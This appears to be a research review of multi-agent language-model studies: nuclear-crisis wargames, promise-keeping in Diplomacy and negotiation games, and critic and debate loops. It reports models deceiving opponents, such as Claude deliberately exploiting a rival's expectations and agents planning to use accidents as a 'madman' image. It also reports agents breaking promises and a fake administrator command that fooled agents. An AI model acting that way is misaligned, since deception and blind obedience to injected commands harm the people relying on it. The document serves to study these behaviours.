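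### A reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when the scenario had no deadline. In one of them, a dispute that tested an alliance, Claude judged that GPT-5.2 had backed down at turn 10 from a nuclear threat to signalling, and took this as proof that GPT-5.2 lacked resolve. By turn 13 Claude was using tactical nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond with "appropriate measures" but stayed at 125, and Claude won. Claude had treated the record of GPT-5.2's restraint in its prompt as evidence that it could escalate safely.

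The same kind of reputation misled Gemini in a game where GPT-5.2 led Alpha. The prompt told each side that its rival wanted to overthrow its government, and the game was to end at turn 20. For most of the game, GPT-5.2 announced more action than it took. The last three turns went as follows.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | Action it chose | Action the program carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Nuclear posturing (175) | Nuclear posturing (175) | 175 |
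| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Major conventional operations (80) | 80 |
| 19 | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | 1000 |

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 moved tactical nuclear weapons forward, as it had announced. On turn 18, it signalled a direct nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional assault. Gemini's prompt for turn 19 included both the threat and the order. Gemini cited "a consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and predicted that GPT-5.2 would again avoid nuclear weapons and launch an all-out conventional effort (rung 100).

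GPT-5.2 was meanwhile behind on territory with only one more turn to come. It reasoned that Gemini was about to widen its nuclear attacks and that failing to match them would make defeat certain. It chose multiple tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, and Gemini lost the game. Without the accident, Gemini's forecast would still have been 625 points too low.

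Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, though he leaves open whether it meant to. The reasons he quotes from GPT-5.2 are about territory and time, with no mention of what Gemini believed. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was accurate, but Gemini couldn't read it until after the strike. The simplest explanation is that Gemini drew a reasonable inference from the record, but GPT-5.2's situation had changed.

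There is better evidence that Claude exploited expectations on purpose. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, quotes Claude reasoning that its rival expected more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Over the whole tournament, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of the ladder. Actions between 200 and 500 on the ladder exceeded its signals 70% of the time, and those above 500 did so 60% of the time. Part of this pattern comes from sorting by the action taken, because an unusually violent move is more likely to exceed its signal than to fall below it. Opponents also see a signal only after the turn it refers to, so a false signal can't deceive them about that turn and can only affect what they expect later.

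### What changed when there was a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of its eight deadline games. The median of its highest action per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline.

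A deadline gives an agent a reason to strike late, because the opponent has little or no time left to retaliate. The known last period gave agents the same reason in Chupilkin's games. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It was behind, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won with a tactical nuclear strike. But deadlines had little effect on the other two models. Claude's average action was 187 without a deadline and 198 with one, while Gemini's was 183 without and 180 with. If the deadline alone caused the escalation, their actions should have changed more.

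The deadline games also had higher stakes and a clearer objective. Their scenarios included an imminent first strike and a plot to destroy the government, and one prompt added that "all options must be considered" despite the nuclear taboo. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these differences, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even though it had been told that its survival depended on attacking. That comparison favours the deadline as the explanation, but he describes it only in passing.

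He attributes GPT-5.2's usual restraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers human raters prefer. Raters tend to dislike aggressive answers, so the model may have learned to avoid escalation even when it would win. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure can overcome. This would also explain why GPT-5.2 kept describing its strikes as limited. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation.

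### Why nobody conceded anything

Eight of the 30 rungs are conciliatory, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint and a proposed ceasefire to surrender. No agent picked any of them in some 650 choices. Agents did become less violent at times, but the most accommodating move any of them made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A more ordinary explanation is that the game's rules penalize concessions. If the opponent is carrying out a conventional assault, scored at 80, an agent that stays at 0 faces a gap of 80 points, while one that proposes a ceasefire, scored at −15, faces a gap of 95 and loses more territory. A ceasefire also cannot end the game, which ends only with a decisive lead,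 a surrender, mutual all-out war or the turn limit. The scenarios also describe at length what an agent will suffer if it loses or backs down, and none of them mentions a benefit from settling.

The scoring can't be the whole explanation, though. The agents saw the result of each turn but never the numbers. GPT-5.2 also accepted steady losses in the open-ended games to avoid a nuclear exchange, so it was not simply maximising territory and had good reason to try a ceasefire.

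### Threats and accidents

Opponents stepped down on the next turn after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. For actions at 450 or above, the rate was 18% in Payne's main text and 14% in an appendix, based on 28 cases. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deter. Establishing that would require knowing how often opponents stepped down after conventional moves, because 25% could be higher or lower than usual. Counting responses to threats also misses the cases in which deterrence worked best, where the likely consequences kept an agent from attacking at all.

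Crises developed differently depending on the pair of models. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 and finished in 19. Two copies of GPT-5.2 never passed 125. This resembles the simple model of two hostile agents described earlier, in which one mild agent can keep a conflict from escalating without limit. But each of these pairs played only one game.

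High mutual credibility did not always speed up a conflict. Its effect depended on the behaviour each agent had led the other to expect. When Claude played itself, each copy found the other highly credible, and they reached nuclear action by turn 4 and a knockout by turn 7. The copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly but spent 40 turns avoiding a war.

Accidents happened 46 times, across 18 of the 21 games. The program notified agents of their own accidents and suggested they consider signalling that the act was unintended, but none ever did so. Some planned to exploit the misunderstanding. One copy of Gemini reasoned that its accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it could use this "madman" image to hold its gains. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had "a consistent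 escalation bias".

These accidents could provide the tournament's cleanest test of the feedback loop because the program assigned them at random, with known probabilities. Researchers could compare an opponent's next move after an accidental escalation with its next move when the same original choice was carried out as intended. The difference would show how much hostility an unprovoked shock adds to the following turn, and whether it then fades. Payne quotes the agents' reactions but does not make this comparison.

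### Training text or game design?

Rivera and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Panda and Reddie (2026) develop this argument in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while officials' private doubts rarely reach a training set. A model trained on this record would have seen many justifications for escalating and few for accepting defeat. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but admit that reasoning about how models weigh such influences is "fraught with uncertainty".

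Some evidence is consistent with the idea that models learn to escalate from their training text. GPT-4-Base, the model closest to its raw training text, was by far the most likely to launch a nuclear attack in the 2024 wargames. However, it also follows instructions poorly, and the researchers had to leave past actions out of its prompts to make them fit. The language a model reasons in also seems to matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

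Training text is a poor explanation for the differences between GPT-5.2's open-ended games and its deadline games, because the same model, trained on the same text, played both. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more prone to escalate, but Payne hypothesizes that it makes GPT-5.2 more restrained.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that simulated crises escalate because of how the games are designed. They set up a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, over an old border dispute. In the first version, the agents set their own agendas. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the agents again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third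 version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the agents used nuclear weapons.

Within this set of games, the instruction to Red is the most likely cause of the change, but League and Dawson ran each version too few times to rule out chance. The comparison with Payne's games is harder to interpret. Payne's agents picked from a menu of mostly hostile acts, whereas League and Dawson let agents describe any move they liked. League and Dawson say they don't know whether the goals or the format caused the difference. They propose a test of a few hundred runs, using one version of one model and one scenario, that would vary only the goals and the format.

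The explanation based on objectives also fits GPT-5.2's record, because its escalation came in the games with a stated victory condition. It fits Claude's record less well, because Claude escalated about as far in games without one. However, the prompts for those games still included a warning against looking weak.

Other experiments confirm that wording matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested agents in a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland, and escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when an added prompt primed the models for coercion. Rules about how a game ends matter too. In Payne's tournament, every contest between different models produced a winner. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining, and in which nuclear use usually stayed limited.

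### Nuclear advice without an opponent

Asking models for a single decision helps show what interaction adds. Jensen and colleagues did this in August 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than those in the tournament. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and the models recommended one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

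Much of the gap between 1.9% and 95% would arise even without interaction between the agents. If two agents each had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on every turn, regardless of what the other did, about 46% of 16-turn games would contain at least one nuclear strike. The remaining difference could come from feedback between the agents, but it could equally come from the harsher scenarios, the scoring or the inclusion of threats in the 95%.

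The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models more likely to choose a nuclear option. Similarly, in the tournament, pressure greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior but had little effect on the other models. Such variation also means that 21 games, most of them never repeated, are too few to establish how a model typically behaves. Newer models have since replaced the three in the tournament, as Payne expected.

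### How experts played a similar crisis

The simulations had no human players, so these results don't show that models are more warlike than people would be in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with an earlier generation of models. In its two-move game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised a US president during a confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game.

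GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were not consistently more or less aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when it was given the president's priorities, even though these were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

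The human experts often escalated too. Between the two moves, the AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Expert teams that had acted aggressively before the misfire did so again afterwards 94% of the time. Those that had tried to calm things down turned aggressive 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. So the models were less likely than people to stay restrained, but a good deal of the escalation came from the situation.

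In this experiment a single model wrote each team's whole discussion, so there were no separate agents to influence one another. The simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did, but longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. Some escalation can therefore build up within one model's text before any opponent responds.

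### Turning the escalation down

If wording and settings can raise escalation, they should also be able to lower it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 wargames with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. They tried three short additions to the prompt and a lower temperature, which makes a model's choices less random. They ran each version ten times, and the table shows the average escalation score per nation.

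| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | | −8% |
| Private reflection on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Private reflection on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Making the agents write about how to avoid escalation reduced it a lot, while giving them information about it had little effect. The effect of temperature probably has a different cause. At a high temperature, a model will occasionally pick an action to which it assigns a low probability, and a single nuclear strike scores 60. The other agents read about the strike the next day, so one random choice can also change what they do.

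Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak support for that, and the agents still escalated. On the final day, the average score was 11.1 with the original prompt and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt, a reduction of about 42%. The reduction over the whole game was 57%, so the prompt seems to have lost some of its effect as the history of hostile acts grew longer.

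All eight nations also received the same prompt, so each agent that had thought about de-escalation faced seven others that had too. A government that added such a prompt to its own system could not count on its rivals to do the same. GPT-5.2 showed similar restraint in its open-ended games, but its opponents didn't, and it lost all of them.

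## How do agents treat promises when they negotiate and form alliances?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each leading a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. Of the map's 75 provinces, 34 contain supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can maintain. Each power starts with three or four centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Before each move, the players talk in private, then submit secret orders that take effect simultaneously. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province usually fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

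In Diplomacy, a promise such as "my fleet will support your army into Belgium" is specific enough to check against the orders, which every player sees before the next round of talks. Whether a player kept a promise can then change what the others offer, believe and do, which makes the game good for studying feedback loops.

Meta's Cicero, which reached human-level play in 2022, combined a language model trained on human games with a separate planning system. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive systems, argues that Cicero made commitments it never intended to keep.

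### How a general-purpose model plays

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a program that lets ordinary language models play the board game Diplomacy without special training. It turns the board into text that lists each unit's neighbouring provinces, nearest enemies and nearest supply centres to capture. The prompt also contains past orders and their results, a private diary, and the agent's rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

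In each turn the agents exchange several rounds of messages, privately or with everyone. Each agent then writes a private summary of what it has agreed to, whether it intends to keep those agreements and what it plans to do. The prompt includes a warning that the agent won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it may not consider any promise it left out of the summary. The agent then chooses its orders, and the results go into every agent's next prompt.

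The model under test always played France. The other six powers ran on Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model with 24 billion parameters.

### Which promises agents break

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted the promises into four kinds: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality, joint attack, and support for another player's units. A second copy read France's next orders and decided whether France had kept its promises. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

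| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Each of the four models broke between 60% and 78% of its promises to attack or support, but kept at least half of its defensive promises and most of its promises of neutrality. Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi broke 51.2%. Kimi promised joint attacks much more often than Gemini, but this explains little of the gap. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

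Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise would restrict their strategy, and break the most restrictive ones. But the simulation's design could also explain the pattern, because it made promises of support harder to keep than promises of neutrality. An agent can stay neutral towards one power by attacking another, whereas a promise of support requires one exact order. The prompt's list of possible orders left out support for other powers' units, so agents had to work those orders out themselves. The game engine also rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Some apparent betrayals may therefore have been failed attempts to help.

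The scoring probably inflates the figures for attacks too. The first judge counted phrases like "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a suggested joint attack could count as a broken promise even if the other player had turned it down. Duffy and colleagues checked the judging on 50 messages by comparing GPT-4o with itself at three temperature settings. The 84% agreement they found shows that the judge was fairly consistent, but the check didn't test whether its judgments were correct.

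The weak opponents are another limitation, because Kimi behaved very differently against a strong one. In one game, it played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. Kimi gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia moved on Ankara the next turn. When Russia eliminated it, Kimi accepted defeat graciously and passed on intelligence about Italy.

Alliances may also hold an agent back. In games without messages, o3 outscored Kimi by 3.1 points. With messages, the difference was only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3, which stayed on good terms with the other powers even as it grew, was reluctant to take territory from its friends.

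### From an ultimatum to an invasion

One of Kimi's games as France shows how a promise can lead to an attack. In autumn 1906, Kimi told Italy to withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, it promised to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. It threatened Italy with "war with a French boot on your throat" if it refused.

Italy did everything France had asked. It was a bad bargain, because France's supposed concession put a French army in Tuscany, next to Rome, one of Italy's home centres. Before invading, France wrote in its private diary in spring 1908 that the army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy" and that a fleet could support a move into Rome.

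The diary shows that the invasion was deliberate, but not that France was already planning it when it made the offer in 1906. The quoted entry comes a year and a half later in game time and doesn't mention the agreement. The promise tracker might have missed this betrayal, because it checked only the orders that immediately followed a promise, and France may have moved to Tuscany straight away, as it had said it would.

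### Deception, a changed plan or a lost thread?

An agent may break a promise because it never meant to keep it, because it later saw a better option, or because it had lost track of the promise by the time it acted. The action looks the same in all three cases. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out in its analysis of Diplomacy games that even a clear breach can be an honest mistake. Private reasoning that the agent wrote between the promise and the action is better evidence of why it broke the promise than the action alone.

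In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) collected such reasoning in 720 games between pairs of agents. The agents buy materials from a shared supply to complete private projects. They exchange up to five messages each and then buy simultaneously. If their combined requests for any material exceed the supply, neither earns anything. Each game has four rounds.

In one game, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted. When it was time to buy, the first agent calculated its best purchase from scratch and ordered 2 stone and 10 wood. There were only 10 units of wood, so both earned nothing. The researchers call this "proposer amnesia". The agent still assumed that its partner would take stone "as discussed", but it left its own limit of 8 wood out of the calculation. Deception is an unlikely explanation,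 because the agent would have earned more by keeping the deal.

Another agent proposed taking 6 stone and some gold, and its partner agreed to take the other 4 stone. The proposer then worked out that 10 stone would earn it 27 points and announced in its last message that it was taking all 10. It broke the agreement but hardly deceived its partner, because it declared the change openly.

In the first round of a third game, one agent's partner promised to concentrate on silicon, then bought as much fibre as possible. Before round 2, the agent reasoned privately, "They lied to me!" It told the partner that it was leaning towards fibre this time, and the partner said it was thinking of silicon. The agent then bought 9 silicon and the partner bought 5, which together exceeded the supply, so the round yielded nothing. The agent's message was misleading, but it's unclear whether it meant to mislead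 or changed its mind after hearing the partner's plan.

Across all the games, a language-model judge found abandoned agreements in 17.1% of rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much. Showing a pair of agents each other's projects lowered the rate only from 14.8% to 13.8%, so ignorance of the partner's needs is not the main cause. In the games with the most conflict, pairs still did much better when they could exchange messages, earning 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0% without messages.

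In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made forgetting less likely by including the agent's public announcement and the other players' announcements in the prompt that asked what the agent would actually do. Nine models played six kinds of one-round game and departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Agents broke their word 73% of the time when they could gain from it without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

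GPT-5.1 then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. The lowest score meant that the agent never mentioned its announcement, and the highest meant that it reasoned strategically, for example by noting that nobody could see its choice. For most models, most scores were low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving. But the researchers had written the announcements, so the models had never formed an intention they could keep or betray. The prompt also asked for only "brief reasoning", and an agent may notice a conflict without writing it down. The result better supports the conclusion that these models give a stated commitment little weight when breaking it offers a higher payoff.

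An agent's private text can also sound more sinister than the actions it describes. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies a Diplomacy diary entry as "Machiavellian Self-Reflection" because the agent boasts of having managed all the other powers. The entry describes accepting a truce and negotiating a non-aggression deal.

Some broken promises have causes outside the agent's own plans. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *SPIN-Bench* that interacting with many other players could make the reasoning of o1, an early reasoning model, less coherent. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that in group chats, larger models and those that reason at length dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, whether or not that person had the right to release them from it.

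Experiments could separate the explanations better than transcripts do. If betrayals fell when researchers showed agents their own promises beside the list of possible orders, that would mean agents had been losing track of what they promised. The private summaries in Duffy's program could help explain the remaining betrayals. An agent is deceiving its ally if it promises support and privately notes that it won't provide it, whereas an agent that notes a sincere intention and then orders something else has changed its plan or lost track. The published betrayal rates can't be used to distinguish these cases because they compare only messages with orders.

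### How people and models negotiate

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the messages in 4,000 human games for eight tactics: discussing moves, giving reasons, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts.

Players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Talkative players use more of every tactic, so Li and colleagues adjusted for message length. After that adjustment, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, but giving reasons, reassuring and sharing information were associated with worse results. Players may offer reassurance mainly when an alliance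 is already in trouble, so this doesn't show that reassurance hurts them.

Candour worked in one of the human exchanges. Turkey told Italy that it would move that turn as if Italy were still hostile, but that it wanted to cooperate afterwards. Italy proposed an alliance based on "complete honesty and trust", left Bulgaria and sent its fleets west. Turkey then occupied Bulgaria.

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had three small models write the next message. All three models offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less than people did. The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 messages from successful human negotiations, which made their style somewhat more like people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies.

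The models submitted no orders, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept their promises or won more games. A promise can also sound cooperative without making sense. One of the trained models offered to move an army from Belgium to Moscow, which no army can do in a single turn. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes a similar problem outside games, in which agents promise things they have no means of delivering in their deployment.

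To test what persuades a model, Duffy and colleagues had Mistral-Small play six powers that all regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one turn of negotiations to improve relations. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A message posing as an administrator's command, which the other agents had no reason to obey, succeeded 31% of the time. An agent that accepts false commands can lose an ally even if neither side has considered a promise.

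### When agreements are binding

In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents cannot break a signed deal. Six countries trade for 20 quarters and negotiate once a year. When two agents reach an agreement, the program translates it into specific tariffs or import shares, checks that these are possible, prompts both sides to sign, and applies the terms automatically.

A buyer may receive less than a signed deal promised. In an invented example, an exporter can produce 100 units but has promised 80 to one buyer and 60 to another. If the buyers have equal priority, the program delivers about 57 units to the first and 43 to the second. Deals also affect outsiders. If an importer grants one supplier a 30% share, the other suppliers must divide the remaining 70%.

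Kong and colleagues scored each country out of 100 on growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and its import and export targets. The table compares five kinds of agent, the last three of which used GPT-4o-mini. TACTIC, the researchers' own design, reviews the results of its past deals and keeps a profile of each partner.

| Agent | Talks ending in agreement | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
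| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Prompted model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Model with memory | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

In Kong and colleagues' results, the agreement rate and the value of the deals rank the five agents in the same order, although the researchers argue that the agreement rate is a poor proxy for value. The agreement rate is a worse guide to the size of the differences, since going from 35% to 75% agreement came with about 10 more points and going from 75% to 85% came with nearly 12.

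TACTIC's advantage seems to come partly from learning which deals produce results. In one series of games, it asked a partner to buy more vehicles and got almost nothing. In a later game, it instead asked for a larger share of the partner's machinery imports, along with a small tariff cut. The unmet part of its machinery export target fell from 22% to 9%.

Over 20 successive games against the same prompted model, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. Learning probably accounts for only about half of that gain. A version that carried nothing over between games also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2, so the later games may have been easier. Kong and colleagues designed the game and the agent together, and they acknowledge that TACTIC's advantage may not extend to simpler kinds of bargaining.

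The feedback that helps TACTIC can also be unfair to its partners. When a partner delivers less than expected under a signed deal, TACTIC lowers its estimate of that partner's reliability, even if the partner ran out of capacity. In the energy-crisis version of the game, which halves one exporter's capacity, that exporter could lose its partners' trust without breaking a promise.

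## Does criticism from other agents improve an agent's decisions?

TACTIC improved its trade deals by reviewing its own past results. In other designs, the reviewer is a different agent. A critic may read a player's finished game and advise the player before the next one. In multi-agent debate, agents answer the same question and criticize each other's answers.

### A critic between games

*Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023) describes an early critic loop in which two agents bargained over the price of a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10, and they bargained until they agreed on a price or gave up. A critic running on the same model as one of the players then read that player's past games and any earlier advice, and wrote three suggestions. The player took the suggestions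 and its old dialogue into the next game, while its opponent had no memory of earlier games.

In one example, a seller running on Claude Instant got $16 for a balloon in its first game. The critic advised it to stress how rare and special the balloon was. In the second game, the seller described the balloon as handcrafted by expert artisans and got $17.

The table shows average selling prices over 500 games. For the middle column, the researchers wrote ten tips in advance and gave the seller three of them at random.

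| Seller | First game | After random tips | After the critic's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

The random tips weren't based on the first game, yet they worked about as well as the critic's. So the results give little evidence that the critic's reading of the game mattered. Fu and colleagues also don't report any games in which the seller played again with the dialogue from the first game but no advice, so part of the gain may come from having a previous price to beat.

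When play continued for five games, higher prices came with more failed deals. If the balloon had cost the seller $10, raising the price from $16 to $17 would increase total profit only if it lost the seller fewer than one deal in seven. Buyers were harder to help. The two weaker models hardly improved as buyers, while advice lowered the average price by $1.20 for Claude 1.3 and by $3 for GPT-4.

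*NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025) compared coached players with uncoached ones. Two GPT-4o agents negotiated the price of a laptop 20 times. After each negotiation, a coach read the transcript and its player's score, then added one sentence of strategy to that player's prompt. Buyers did best when only they had a coach. Coaching only the seller barely raised the seller's average score, and caused many negotiations to fail when the limit was 10 turns instead of 20. The fewest negotiations failed when both sides had a coach.

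Coaching therefore helped buyers more here, whereas it helped sellers more with the weaker models in the balloon game. Mangla and colleagues drew new price limits at random for each negotiation, so 20 negotiations per version are too few to determine which role benefits more.

### Advice with and without play

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested written advice in three deduction games, in which a minority of players have secret roles and try to avoid discovery. Each model acted as its own critic and played against copies of itself that did not receive the advice. The table shows how often the minority side won with GPT-5-mini, with each figure based on 60 games.

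| Advice | Werewolves | Spyfall | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| General tips, written without seeing the rules | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Playbook from the rules, criticised and rewritten twice | 18% | 33% | 2% |
| Lessons from the last three losses | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Playbook from ten games of self-play | 67% | 32% | 37% |

Differences of around ten points could easily be chance, but three of the changes are much larger. The playbook based on actual games greatly helped the Werewolves. The playbook that the model had criticised twice without playing any games hurt them, and it badly hurt the spies in Resistance. This second playbook told spies to sabotage every mission that included both of them, which exposed both. It also told players in Werewolves to cast trial votes to see who would defend the target. Villagers who followed this advice cast 48% of their votes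 against a Werewolf, compared with 68% without it.

Two rounds of criticism had not removed these flaws, but the harm came from specific advice rather than the method itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B used the same method to write playbooks that contained neither instruction, and its results hardly changed.

The improvement didn't build up over repeated revisions either. Across both sides of all three games, the first playbook from self-play raised GPT-5-mini's rating by 51 Elo points, enough to turn an even chance of winning into about 57%. After further rounds of play and rewriting, the gain over the original model was only 0 to 19 points. An agent that revises often may also sometimes make things worse. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) followed 12 models and found that even the best reviser, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded in only 78.6% of its corrections.

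Useful reflection doesn't always need a second agent, as Elbaum and Panter found when private reflection made their wargame agents less violent.

### Debate among equals

Du et al. and Liang et al. introduced early debate procedures in 2023. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) recounts that both groups measured whether answers improved after models exchanged and revised them.

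*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used a common version of the procedure. Each agent first answers a question alone. The program then shows each agent its own answer and the others' answers, with their reasoning, and prompts it to revise its own answer, using them "as additional advice". All agents revise at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

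A debate involves several attempts as well as communication, so better results than a single attempt don't show that the communication helped. A fairer comparison is a vote, known as self-consistency, in which the same model answers several times independently and the most common answer is chosen.

### Why expected belief stays constant

Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws its answer from them.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

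Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, S its total weight and n the number of answers it reads. The weight on the right answer is pS. If all n agents have the same belief, they will give np right answers on average, so the expected belief after the round is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

The expected belief is therefore the same after any number of rounds. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

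Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. After one round, each agent's new belief depends on how many of the three were right.

| Right answers | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.75 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, the same as the agents' starting belief. A majority vote on their first answers is right when at least two of the three agents are right, which has a probability of 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648. With five independent agents the probability would be 0.683, and with nine it would be 0.733.

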